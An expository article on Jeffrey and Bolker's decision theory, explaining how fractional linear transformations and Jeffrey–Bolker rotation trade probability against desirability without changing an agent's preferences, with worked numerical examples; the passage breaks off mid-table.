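# Fractional linear transformations and the trade-off between probability and desirability

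## Ranking propositions by how welcome they would be

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires ought to fit together with her choices. In this field, a fractional linear transformation rescales the numbers for belief and desire together without changing any preference. The idea belongs to a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms and the main theorems for it. An agent in this theory ranks propositions by how welcome their truth would be. From the ranking one can recover a probability for each proposition, which measures how likely she thinks it is, and a desirability, which measures how good she expects things to be if it is true.

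The ranking does not fully determine the probabilities and desirabilities. Unless desirability is unbounded both above and below, the same ranking also fits numbers that make good propositions more probable and bad ones less probable, or the reverse, with the desirabilities adjusted to compensate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer people's beliefs from their preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) suggests it as a possible reason why economists have neglected Jeffrey's work.

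### Propositions and news

A proposition is anything that can be true or false, for example that it will rain tomorrow, that the bank has failed, or that you take your umbrella. Philosophers commonly treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete way things could be. The proposition that it will rain tomorrow is then the set of all worlds in which it rains tomorrow, and it is true if the actual world is in the set.

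When propositions are sets of worlds, the logical connectives are operations on sets. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) uses the propositions "I have a refreshing swim with friends" and "I get cramp". "Swim and cramp" is the set of worlds in both, "swim or cramp" is the set of worlds in at least one, and "not swim" is the set of all worlds outside "swim". Two propositions are incompatible if they have no world in common. The set of all worlds is the proposition T, which is true in every world. The empty set is the impossible proposition, which the agent's ranking excludes.

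Most decision theories keep acts, events and outcomes apart, but Jeffrey treated all of them as propositions. "I take my umbrella" differs from "it rains" only in that the agent has the power to make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the uncomfortable part of the theory, since the agent seems to look at her own options from outside, as she would look at the weather. Broome's swim example illustrates a reason for treating them alike. A theory with a separate class of outcomes needs things whose value does not depend on what the agent believes. But the value of a refreshing swim depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, the value of swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely she is to drown, and it is hard to see where this would stop.

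Preferring one proposition to another, in Jeffrey's sense, means that you would rather learn that the first is true. This can differ from being disposed to choose it. In Broome's example, you and your twin each decide separately whether to act nice or nasty. If both act nice, you each get 5; if both act nasty, you each get 1; and if only one acts nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Whatever your twin does, you gain by acting nasty. But the two of you think alike, so the news that you will act nice is also evidence that she will, which makes it better news than learning that you will act nasty. Many people conclude that it would be a mistake to follow Jeffrey's theory here. Broome replies that this objection counts against it as a theory of decision but not as a theory of valuation, that is, of which propositions it would be better to have true. The results about scales concern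 the ranking itself, so they hold however that dispute is settled.

### Probability, desirability and total value

P(A) is the probability of a proposition A. P(T) = 1, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) when A and B cannot both be true.

Desirability, V, is not additive. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a picnic that will take place in one of three parks. Suppose Alder Park and Buckeye Park would suit you equally well. Then you should be exactly as pleased to hear "Alder or Buckeye" as to hear "Alder", whereas you would be twice as pleased if desirabilities added. If you like Alder better than Buckeye, "Alder or Buckeye" should fall somewhere between the two, and where it falls depends on what you believe. Someone who thinks Buckeye very unlikely will find "Alder or Buckeye" almost as welcome as "Alder".

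Jeffrey's rule makes this exact. For incompatible A and B,

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of "A or B" is the average of the desirabilities of A and of B, each weighted by its probability given that "A or B" is true. If we weighted them by their unconditional probabilities instead, every improbable proposition would have a desirability close to zero, even though a very unlikely proposition can be wonderful or terrible.

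The products in the numerator turn out to be worth a name of their own. Let total value be Q(A) = P(A)·V(A). Multiplying both sides of Jeffrey's rule by P(A or B) gives

Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B).

Total value Q adds over incompatible propositions as probability P does, except that Q can be negative. Desirability is the quotient V = Q/P. Broome regards Q as only a convenient construction, and that seems right psychologically, since nobody has a feeling whose strength is a probability times a desirability. But Q is easier to work with mathematically than V, because two additive functions are much easier to handle than one additive function and one average.

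V(T) is the value of the status quo. To learn T is to learn nothing, so a proposition is good news if its desirability is above V(T) and bad news if below. A common convention sets V(T) = 0. Then Q(A) + Q(not A) = Q(T) = 0, so the total values of a proposition and its negation are equal in size and opposite in sign.

A small example will serve from here on. Suppose the possible worlds fall into three cells, Good, Neutral and Bad, with these numbers:

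| Proposition | P | V | Q = P·V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Neutral | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/4 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Good or Neutral | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Good or Bad | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral or Bad | 3/4 | −1/3 | −1/4 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lower four rows follow from the upper three. For "Good or Neutral", the probabilities add up to 3/4 and the total values to 1/4, so V = (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. The agent therefore ranks Good first and "Good or Neutral" second. Neutral, "Good or Bad" and T are tied for third, followed by "Neutral or Bad" and then Bad.

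Bolker's theorem needs more than the example's seven propositions, so suppose also that each cell divides endlessly into parts that the agent finds equally desirable. One could imagine a long series of coin tosses that she does not care about. "Good, and the first toss lands heads" has probability 1/8 and desirability 1, and the second toss splits it again. A collection of propositions is atomless if every member, apart from the impossible one, divides in this way into more specific members. An atomless collection contains no proposition that is true in only one world, because such a proposition would have no parts. The usual defence of assuming atomlessness in general is also that however finely we describe a situation, we can add how some coin would land. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which models agents who refine their own values, adopts Jeffrey and Bolker's framework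 partly for this feature, since agents who come to understand more can split coarse propositions into finer ones.

In the enlarged example, the desirability of any proposition is (g − b)/(g + n + b), where g, n and b are the probabilities it takes from Good, Neutral and Bad.

### Bolker's axioms

So far the ranking has been derived from the numbers. Bolker started with a bare ranking and asked what conditions it must meet for suitable numbers to exist. *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (Bolker 1966) contains the mathematics, and *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) applies it to Jeffrey's theory. Bolker had originally hoped to prove theorems about structures that occur in quantum mechanics, but by his own account he never came close.

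The propositions must form a Boolean algebra, a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". The algebra must be atomless and complete. Completeness means that it contains the disjunction of any set of its members, even an infinite one. Bolker placed four conditions on the ranking itself.

- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two propositions, and her comparisons are transitive: if A is at least as welcome as B, and B as C, then A is at least as welcome as C.
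- **Continuity.** The ranking has no jumps. If a sequence of ever weaker, or ever stronger, propositions closes in on A, then anything the agent ranks strictly above A also ranks above all members of the sequence from some point on, and likewise for anything strictly below.
- **Averaging.** If A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If she finds them equally welcome, "A or B" is level with both.
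- **Impartiality.** Suppose A and B are incompatible and equally welcome, and C is incompatible with both and is not level with them. If "A or C" is level with "B or C", then the same holds for every other proposition that one puts in the place of C.

Averaging is the characteristic condition of the theory and the easiest to accept. In an example from the online essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, someone who prefers visiting the Museum of Jurassic Technology to visiting the Getty Museum should rank a visit to one or the other between the two. Less obviously, averaging also requires every proposition in the ranking to have positive probability. If B had probability zero, V(A or B) would equal V(A) even when A is better than B, which averaging forbids. The agent therefore leaves out of the ranking any proposition she is certain is false.

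Impartiality is a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are also equally probable. Suppose N1 and N2 are separate pieces of the Neutral cell, with probabilities 1/4 and 1/8. Both have desirability 0, so the ranking by itself does not distinguish them. But "N1 or Good" has desirability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, and "N2 or Good" has (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3. The agent prefers "N2 or Good" because adding the smaller piece of Neutral to Good lowers its desirability less, so an observer can tell that N2 is less probable. If we join the pieces to Bad instead, the desirabilities are −1/2 and −2/3. The preference reverses, but it still shows that the pieces have unequal probabilities. If N1 and N2 both had probability 1/8, the agent would be indifferent in both comparisons. Under impartiality, whether the pieces come out equally probable never depends on which third proposition the observer picks.

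Only equally welcome propositions can take this test. Nothing in it compares the probability of Good with the probability of Neutral.

Whether rationality requires impartiality is open to question. Jeffrey wrote candidly, "The axiom is there because we need it." Broome objects that the test detects equal probability because desirabilities average by probability, which is what the axioms are meant to establish. An axiom that makes sense only to someone who already accepts the conclusion gives it weak support. Broome fairly adds that the corresponding postulate in Leonard Savage's theory, the best-known rival, has the same problem. The objection bears on using the axioms to justify the theory, but it does not affect which numbers fit a ranking that satisfies them.

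Bolker's existence theorem is as follows. If a ranking of the propositions in a complete, atomless Boolean algebra (leaving out the impossible one) meets the four conditions, then there are a probability P and an additive function Q such that the agent finds A at least as welcome as B exactly when

Q(A)/P(A) ≥ Q(B)/P(B).

Setting V = Q/P gives a desirability that obeys Jeffrey's rule. A pair (P, V) represents an agent's preferences if V orders propositions exactly as those preferences do.

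Bolker's later retrospective, *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, makes clearer what impartiality contributes to the proof. The quantity x·P(A) − Q(A), where x is any number, is additive over incompatible propositions, increases with x, and is zero exactly when x = V(A). Averaging, ordering and continuity together guarantee that there is a function of x and A that is additive and increasing in the same way, and whose zeros rank the propositions in the agent's order. But this function may be more complicated and not expressible in terms of a single P and Q. Impartiality reduces it to the form x·P(A) − Q(A).

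### Zero and unit

An existence theorem does not establish how many representations there are. Some freedom in the choice of representation is harmless, and the standard example is temperature. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ only in where they put zero and how large they make a degree. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. Calling 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10 is meaningless because the ratio is different in Fahrenheit, but it is meaningful to say that the steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 are equal, since both are 18 degrees Fahrenheit. A scale with just this freedom is unique up to a choice of zero and unit, and any two versions of it, V and V', satisfy V' = aV + b with a positive.

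John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern met this standard for desirability, which they called utility, in 1944. They considered preferences between lotteries with stated chances. Suppose you rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's must be 3/4. If we instead set Amsterdam's at 1 and Cardiff's at 5, Bangkok's must be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In 1954, Savage achieved the same without stated chances, using preferences over a very large set of imaginary acts. His axioms yield exactly one probability function and a utility that is unique once a zero and unit are chosen.

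Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does not in general meet that standard, either for desirability or for probability, and the two failures are connected. Jeffrey's rule, with "not A" in the place of B, can be solved for the probability of A:

P(A) = [V(T) − V(not A)] / [V(A) − V(not A)],

provided A and "not A" are not equally welcome. In the example, V(not Good) = V(Neutral or Bad) = −1/3, so P(Good) = (1/3)/(4/3) = 1/4, as it should be. A full table of desirabilities therefore already contains the probabilities. (Where A and "not A" are level, as with Neutral, subtraction fills the gap: P(Neutral) is P(Good or Neutral) less P(Good).)

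The right-hand side of the formula is a ratio of two differences, so changing the zero and unit doesn't affect it. The constant b cancels in each difference, and a cancels in the division. If desirability allowed only this kind of change, every representation would give the same probabilities. For two representations to differ on P, their desirabilities must be related by a transformation that stretches some parts of the scale more than others but preserves the ranking of propositions.

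## The transformations that leave every preference unchanged

Bolker worked out exactly which changes of scale preserve the ranking. Let (P, V) represent an agent's preferences, with total value Q = P·V, and suppose that she is not simply indifferent between all propositions. A second pair (P', V'), with total value Q', represents the same preferences if and only if there are four numbers a, b, c and d such that

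Q' = aQ + bP

P' = cQ + dP

and the four numbers meet these conditions:

- **Order:** ad − bc > 0.
- **Normalisation:** cV(T) + d = 1.
- **Positivity:** cV(A) + d > 0 for every proposition A in the ranking.

This is Bolker's uniqueness theorem, more or less as Broome states it. Desirability is total value divided by probability, so we can divide the first equation by the second, and then divide top and bottom by P, to get

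V' = (aV + b)/(cV + d).

A function of this shape, one linear expression divided by another, is called a fractional linear transformation or a Möbius transformation. Mathematicians usually allow complex constants and require only that the determinant, ad − bc, is not zero, as in LibreTexts' *Mobius Transformations*. In decision theory the constants are real and the determinant must be positive.

When c = 0, normalisation makes d equal to 1, and the equations reduce to P' = P and V' = aV + b, so only the zero and unit of the desirability scale change. When c is not zero, each proposition's new probability includes a multiple of its old total value, and the desirability scale stretches by different amounts in different places. Similarly, the sleepers of a railway line drawn in perspective stay in order, although the gaps between them shrink with distance. *The Logic of Decision* has a section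 called "Perspective Transformations of Desirability".

### The three conditions

A negative determinant would reverse the ranking. The simplest case is a = −1, b = c = 0 and d = 1, which gives V' = −V and makes Bad the best of the three cells in the running example. If the determinant were zero, V' would be the same for every proposition, and the agent would be indifferent between all of them.

Normalisation requires P'(T) = 1. Since P(T) = 1, the total value of T is V(T), so P'(T) = cV(T) + d and the condition becomes cV(T) + d = 1. Doubling all four constants doubles P' and Q' but leaves their quotient V' unchanged, so normalisation only selects one set of constants out of many that give the same desirabilities. With this one equation to satisfy, three of the four constants are free. Two of them account for the zero and the unit of desirability, leaving one more free constant.

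Positivity keeps every new probability above zero, because P'(A) = P(A)·[cV(A) + d]. It also preserves the ranking. The graph of (av + b)/(cv + d) rises everywhere except at v = −d/c, where the denominator is zero and the curve jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity. The order of the agent's desirabilities is preserved only if they all lie on the same side of this break, and positivity ensures that they do.

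In the running example, the constants a = 1, b = 0, c = −2 and d = 1 satisfy the other two conditions, but the break falls at 1/2, with Good above it and every other proposition in the table below it. Good gets a "probability" of −1/4 and a desirability of −1, while Bad gets a desirability of −1/3, so the best cell now ranks below the worst.

### Why the ranking survives

Suppose now that the constants do meet all three conditions. P' and Q' are additive, since each is a sum of multiples of additive functions, and it follows that V' = Q'/P' obeys Jeffrey's rule. Normalisation and positivity make P' a probability. To check the ranking, take any two propositions A and B and put the difference between their new desirabilities over a common denominator. The terms in acV(A)V(B) and bd cancel, which leaves

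V'(A) − V'(B) = (ad − bc)·[V(A) − V(B)] / {[cV(A) + d]·[cV(B) + d]}.

Both factors in the denominator are positive, and so is ad − bc, so the new difference has the same sign as the old one. A therefore ranks above, below or level with B on the new scale exactly when it did on the old scale.

### One free parameter

The formulas become much simpler if we set the desirability of T at zero in both representations. Then Q(T) = Q'(T) = 0. Applying the equation for Q' to T gives b = 0, and applying the equation for P' to T gives d = 1. What remains is

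P' = P·(1 + cV)

V' = aV/(1 + cV)

with a positive and 1 + cV(A) positive for every A. Broome calls a transformation that meets these conditions "legal"; the word here will be admissible. The constant a only sets the unit, and the one remaining freedom is c. If c is positive, propositions better than the status quo gain probability and those worse than it lose some. If c is negative, the reverse happens. Either way, the further a proposition lies from the status quo, the larger the proportional change.

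The factor 1 + cV(A) is easier to understand by looking at single worlds. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, defines the desirability of A as the expected utility given A, where u is the utility of each possible world. When a = 1, the transformation multiplies each world's weight by 1 + cu and divides its utility by the same factor, so the product of weight and utility does not change. The average multiplier over the worlds in which A is true is 1 + cV(A). (In an atomless collection no single world has a probability of its own, so these weights are strictly densities.) Whether a world is good or bad, its utility moves closer to that of the status quo if the world gains weight and further away if it loses weight.

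The philosopher James Joyce chooses the unit differently. "Bolker's Equations", as *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) calls them, are

P' = P·(1 + cV)

V' = V·(1 + c)/(1 + cV),

which is the form above with a = 1 + c. With this choice, a proposition whose desirability was 1 keeps it, since (1 + c)/(1 + c) = 1. Joyce also asks for slightly more than positivity. The quantity 1 + cV has to be uniformly positive, meaning that it never comes arbitrarily close to zero. This makes a difference only at the very ends of the range of c.

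### The example transformed

Here is the running example with a = 1, first with c = 1/2 and then with c = −1/2. (In this example c can take any value strictly between −1 and 1.)

| Proposition | P | V | P', c = 1/2 | V', c = 1/2 | P', c = −1/2 | V', c = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Good or Neutral | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 | 5/8 | 2/5 |
| Neutral | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
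| Good or Bad | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral or Bad | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 | 7/8 | −2/7 |
| Bad | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 | 3/8 | −2/3 |

For c = 1/2, the factor 1 + cV is 3/2 for Good, 1 for Neutral and 1/2 for Bad. Good's probability therefore rises from 1/4 to 3/8, and its desirability falls from 1 to 2/3. Bad's probability halves, and its desirability falls from −1 to −2. The seven propositions have the same order, with the same ties, in all three columns of desirabilities.

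We can check the rows for disjunctions by calculating them in two ways. By Jeffrey's rule, the new desirability of "Good or Neutral" is the new total value divided by the new probability, (3/8 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0)/(3/8 + 1/2) = (1/4)/(7/8) = 2/7. Applying the transformation directly to the old desirability of 1/3 gives (1/3)/(1 + 1/6), which is also 2/7.

The same holds for the infinitely many finer propositions in the enlarged example. A proposition that takes probabilities g, n and b from the three cells had desirability (g − b)/(g + n + b), and for c = 1/2 this becomes (g − b)/(3g/2 + n + b/2). The numerator is unchanged, and the new denominator is the old one plus half the numerator.

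In the original representation, Good and Bad are equally likely. With c = 1/2, Good is three times as likely as Bad, and with c = −1/2, Bad is three times as likely as Good. Suppose the two values of c describe two people. The first is confident that things will turn out well, but for her the bad outcome would be three times as bad as the good one is good. The second expects the bad outcome, which he would not mind very much, and thinks the good one would be excellent but is unlikely. They have the same preferences between propositions, so nobody could tell them apart by asking which of two pieces of news they would rather hear.

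The transformations do not preserve comparisons between steps on the desirability scale either. Before the transformation, the step from Bad to Neutral is the same size as the step from Neutral to Good. With c = 1/2, the first step is three times as large as the second, and with c = −1/2, it is a third as large. A change of temperature scale, by contrast, preserves the equality of steps.

Any of the three representations could serve as the starting point. With a = 1, total value does not change, so applying a transformation with parameter c and then another with parameter e gives P + cQ + eQ, which is a single transformation with parameter c + e. A transformation with parameter −c therefore undoes one with parameter c. Setting c = 1 turns the second person's numbers into the first person's.

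### Probability and desirability move together

An observer cannot choose the probabilities and desirabilities independently, even if the ranking allows each of them on its own. Suppose we combine the old probabilities with the new desirabilities for c = 1/2. Good and Bad then have probability 1/4 each and desirabilities of 2/3 and −2, so by Jeffrey's rule "Good or Bad" has a desirability of −2/3. But the agent ranks "Good or Bad" level with Neutral, which has a desirability of 0, so the mixed pair does not represent her preferences.

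Each desirability scale allows only one probability function, because the earlier formula P(A) = [V(T) − V(not A)] / [V(A) − V(not A)] holds in every representation. For c = 1/2, the desirabilities of Good and "not Good" are 2/3 and −2/5, so the formula gives P'(Good) = (2/5)/(2/3 + 2/5) = 3/8, as in the table.

The formula also explains why the change in probability has the form it does. Write v and w for the old desirabilities of A and "not A", with V(T) = 0, so that P(A) = −w/(v − w). On the new scale they are av/(1 + cv) and aw/(1 + cw), and the difference between them is a(v − w)/[(1 + cv)(1 + cw)]. Putting these into the formula gives

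P'(A) = [−aw/(1 + cw)] · [(1 + cv)(1 + cw)] / [a(v − w)] = P(A)·(1 + cv).

This is the same equation for P' as before, but we have now derived it from the change in desirability alone, so that change determines the new probabilities.

Bolker remarks that any two of probability, total value and desirability determine the third. Desirability alone determines the other two, but probability does not, because we can't infer anything about what a person wants from her probabilities alone.

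### Why there are no others

The remaining step is to show that every other representation of the ranking comes from a transformation of this kind. The proof uses a fact about measures, which are functions that add over incompatible propositions, including infinite sequences of them. A signed measure may also take negative values. P is a measure and Q is a signed measure.

The same is true of uP − Q, the quantity from the existence theorem, for each level of desirability u. It is zero for propositions at that level, positive for worse ones and negative for better ones.

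Let (P', V') be another representation of the same ranking. Let some proposition ranked neither top nor bottom have desirability u on the old scale and u' on the new one. Any worse proposition is below u on the old scale and u' on the new, and any better proposition is above both. Hence uP − Q and u'P' − Q' always have the same sign.

On an atomless collection, two signed measures that always have the same sign, and that take both positive and negative values, must be proportional. If m and m' are two such measures, each proposition A can be plotted as the point (m(A), m'(A)). A theorem that Aleksei Lyapunov published in 1940, which Bolker cites in the 1966 paper, implies that these points form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the line segment between any two of its points. Because the signs agree, every point is in the upper right quarter of the plane, in the lower left quarter,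 or at the origin. A segment from a point in the upper right to a point in the lower left must stay in the set, so it cannot enter the other two quarters and must pass through the origin. Since this is true for every such pair, all the points lie on one straight line through the origin, and m' = km for some positive number k.

Applied to one level, this gives u'P' − Q' = k(uP − Q). Applied to a second level, with desirabilities s and s', it gives s'P' − Q' = h(sP − Q), where h is again positive but may differ from k. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Q':

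(u' − s')P' = (ku − hs)P + (h − k)Q.

Since u' and s' are different numbers, we can divide by u' − s' and find that P' is a multiple of P plus a multiple of Q. Substituting this into either equation shows the same for Q', which gives the two equations of the theorem. Normalisation and positivity follow because P' is a probability that is never zero for a proposition in the ranking. The determinant is positive because otherwise the transformation would not preserve the order.

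In the example with c = 1/2, u = 1/3 and u' = 2/7 at the level of "Good or Neutral", and s = s' = 0 at the level of T. Direct calculation gives k = 6/7 and h = 1. The coefficient of Q in P' is then (1 − 6/7)/(2/7) = 1/2, which equals c.

The proof assumes that the collection is atomless, and the theorem fails without that assumption. Suppose the agent ranked only the seven propositions in the table. Then we could keep the desirabilities of the three cells at 1, 0 and −1 but change their probabilities to 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. The desirability of "Good or Neutral" would fall from 1/3 to 1/7, but the ranking of the seven propositions would stay the same. No admissible transformation can make this change, because every one multiplies the probability of Neutral by 1.

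The change alters some preferences once finer propositions are included. Let half-Bad be the proposition that Bad is true and the first toss lands heads. Under the original numbers, "Good or half-Bad" has desirability (1/4 − 1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3, the same as "Good or Neutral". Under the altered numbers, "Good or half-Bad" still has desirability 1/3 but "Good or Neutral" has 1/7, so the two are no longer equally desirable. With c = 1/2, both are 2/7.

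### The plane of measures

The proof shows that the ranking determines the set of all combinations xP + yQ, where x and y are any numbers, but not P and Q themselves. This set is a plane, in the sense that it takes two numbers to pick out a member. Every admissible pair P' and Q' generates the same plane. Choosing a representation therefore means choosing which member of the plane to treat as probability and which to treat as total value.

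In his retrospective, Bolker puts this plane at the centre of the theory. For a ranking that meets the other axioms, the measures for the separate levels together span two dimensions exactly when impartiality holds. He then intersects the plane with the set of positive measures, those that are above zero for every possible proposition, since only these can serve as probabilities. The intersection has either one dimension or two.

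If the overlap has one dimension, all the positive measures in the plane are multiples of each other. Only one of them gives T the value 1, so the probability is unique and desirability is fixed up to the choice of zero and unit. This case arises when desirability is unbounded in both directions. If the overlap has two dimensions, it is a wedge containing many measures that are not multiples of each other, and each can be scaled to give a different probability function. In the running example, P + Q/2 and P − Q/2 both lie in the wedge. In notes for a 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker labelled the two cases "classic uniqueness" and "weird (J/B) uniqueness", where J/B stands for Jeffrey and Bolker.

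The plane also shows why the numbers k and h in the proof could differ. The agent's preferences determine which propositions make a level's measure zero, but not the measure's size. We may therefore multiply the measure by any positive factor, which may vary with the level. Bolker notes that fractional linear transformations supply such factors. The algebra gives a factor of (ad − bc)/(cu + d) at level u, which is the same at every level only if c = 0.

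Bolker compared impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and asked what decision theory would look like if one assumed less. The measures might then span three dimensions instead of two. He left it to decision theorists to find interesting rankings of that kind and interpret them.

### History

Jeffrey worked on *The Logic of Decision* from 1960 to 1964. According to Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he finished it at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he spent 1963–64 at the invitation of the logician Kurt Gödel. McGraw-Hill published the book in 1965. In April 1965 Bolker completed a Harvard dissertation with the same title as the 1966 paper on quotients of measures (here, the quotient Q/P). In 1967 he restated the uniqueness theorem for philosophers. A second edition of Jeffrey's book followed in 1983 and a corrected paperback in 1990.

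Gödel's contribution is hard to determine. In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, Jeffrey describes the book as the product of his own long labour and of "Bolker's and Gödel's merciful midwifery (1964)". This is good evidence that both men helped him finish it and that Bolker's help came before the dissertation, but not that Gödel proved any part of the uniqueness theorem. Jeffrey's chapter on equivalent representations opens with a section called "Bolker's Equivalence Theorem", and Broome and Joyce also name the result after Bolker alone.

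## Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

The uniqueness theorem is easier to see on a graph with probability P on the horizontal axis and total value Q on the vertical axis. Each proposition A is an arrow from the origin to the point (P(A), Q(A)). Apart from changes of zero and unit, moving to another representation of the same preferences turns all the arrows together about the origin. This turn is called Jeffrey–Bolker rotation.

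### Propositions as vectors

In the running example, Good is the arrow (1/4, 1/4), Neutral is (1/2, 0) and Bad is (1/4, −1/4). Both coordinates add over incompatible propositions, so joining two such propositions with "or" adds their arrows tip to tail. "Good or Neutral" is therefore (3/4, 1/4). T is (1, 0), and the impossible proposition is the origin. Desirability is Q/P, the slope of the arrow, so the agent prefers the proposition with the greater slope. Because probabilities are positive, all the arrows point right, so the preferred arrow is the one further anticlockwise.

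The length of a proposition's arrow doesn't affect its rank, but it matters when propositions combine. Let A be a quarter of the Good cell, with the arrow (1/16, 1/16), and let B be the rest of Good together with an eighth of Neutral, with the arrow (1/4, 3/16). A has slope 1 and B has slope 3/4, so the agent prefers A. But "A or Bad" has slope −3/5 and "B or Bad" has slope −1/8. The preference reverses because B's arrow is longer, so adding Bad lowers its slope less.

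Vladimir Nesov used a reversal of this kind in 2009 to show that we cannot pick a probability function first and then fit desirabilities to any ranking we like. If A, B and Bad were equally probable, "A or Bad" would have to rank above "B or Bad" whenever A ranked above B, so no choice of desirabilities could produce the agent's actual preferences.

When coin tosses divide the cells endlessly, the tips of the arrows fill a hexagon with corners at the origin, Bad, "Neutral or Bad", T, "Good or Neutral" and Good. The hexagon is symmetrical about the midpoint of T's arrow because the arrows of a proposition and its negation add up to T's. It has no holes or dents, by Lyapunov's convexity theorem. Armstrong and Prikry (1981), in *Liapounoff's theorem for nonatomic, finitely-additive, bounded, finite-dimensional, vector-valued measures*, extend this result from collections of sets to a wide class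 of Boolean algebras, which includes the complete algebras of Bolker's theory.

### Where the picture came from

Vectors of this kind were nearly explicit in the theory from the beginning. Bolker's 1966 paper cites Paul Halmos's 1948 article "The range of a vector measure" as well as Lyapunov. The rotation itself, however, comes from informal online writing.

Nesov started with a finite set of outcomes, each with a probability p and a utility u. One can choose the zero and unit of utility so that every utility is positive and their average is 1. The products q = p·u are then positive and sum to 1, so the measure Q they define has the formal properties of a probability. Nesov called Q "shouldness", plotted events as vectors with coordinates P and Q, and pointed out that one could mix the two measures without changing any preference.

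Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, then proposed treating the vectors as the representation of preference. On this view, the orientation of the axes is arbitrary. Garrabrant's colleague Abram Demski wrote the idea up in 2018, introduced the name "Jeffrey–Bolker rotation" and credited Jeffrey and Bolker with the underlying result. Demski called Q "up", while Bolker, in his notes for the 1998 symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, called it "value" and described it as "discounted desirability".

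### Why a turn is the only new freedom

The equations of the uniqueness theorem, P' = dP + cQ and Q' = bP + aQ, describe a linear map of the plane with determinant ad − bc. When the determinant is positive, the map preserves orientation, so an arrow that lay anticlockwise of another still does afterwards. Geometrically, the theorem's order condition therefore means that the map must not flip the plane over.

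We can carry out any such map in two stages, of which the first is a rotation. Let k be the square root of c² + d², and turn the plane so that the direction (d, c) comes to lie along the horizontal axis. Write p and q for the coordinates of a proposition after the turn. The horizontal coordinate is p = (dP + cQ)/k, which is P' divided by k. Q' is also a combination of P and Q, and so of p and q. The second stage is therefore

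P' = kp

Q' = np + mq

for some number n, with m = (ad − bc)/k. Both k and m are positive. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

V' = (m/k)·(q/p) + n/k.

This is q/p, the slope after the rotation, with a new unit and a new zero. The factor k in the first equation only rescales the probabilities so that T has probability 1. Apart from the rotation, the map makes only these familiar changes.

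The size of the turn determines the parameter c. Turning the plane anticlockwise by an angle θ gives

p = P cos θ − Q sin θ

q = P sin θ + Q cos θ.

If V(T) = 0, the arrow for T moves from (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ). To give T a probability of 1 again we divide by cos θ, which leaves P' = P − Q tan θ = P·(1 − V tan θ). Comparing this with Broome's normalised equation P' = P + cQ shows that

c = −tan θ.

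An anticlockwise turn therefore shifts probability towards bad propositions, and a clockwise turn towards good ones. The representation with c = 1/2 corresponds to a clockwise turn of about 26.6 degrees.

After the rotation, a proposition with desirability V has slope (V + tan θ)/(1 − V tan θ), by the tangent addition formula. T has slope tan θ instead of 0. Subtracting tan θ from every slope and multiplying by cos² θ gives V/(1 − V tan θ), which is V/(1 + cV) with c = −tan θ.

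The angle has meaning only relative to the unit of desirability. If we double all the desirabilities, the arrows become steeper, and the shift that took 26.6 degrees takes only 14. We can also picture the change as a shear, which keeps total value fixed and slides the tip of each arrow sideways by c times its height. The shear leaves T where it was, so it needs no resetting afterwards.

Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, reach the same one-parameter trade-off in a different way. They give axioms for ranking events when there are finitely many consequences, and find that the probabilities compatible with a ranking form an interval ordered by optimism. One probability function is more optimistic than another if, for every pair of consequences, it makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In the running example, the probabilities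 of Good, Neutral and Bad are (1 + c)/4, 1/2 and (1 − c)/4, which become more optimistic as c rises. More optimistic probabilities go with utilities that Samet and Schmeidler call less "content", meaning that further improvements add relatively less utility.

### Two paths and two worlds

Demski illustrates the rotation with a traveller at a fork who thinks two possible worlds equally likely. In L-world the left path leads to a golden city, with desirability 1, and the right path to badlands full of bandits, with desirability −1. In R-world the right path leads to a pleasant village, at 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, at −0.5. The traveller is unsure which path she will take, and assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of world and path.

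Here are the numbers before and after an anticlockwise turn of 30 degrees. The last column divides the turned probabilities by their total, 0.866.

| Proposition | P | V | Q | Turned P | Turned Q | Turned V | Normalised P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in L-world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.092 | 0.342 | 3.73 | 0.11 |
| Right in L-world | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.342 | −0.092 | −0.27 | 0.39 |
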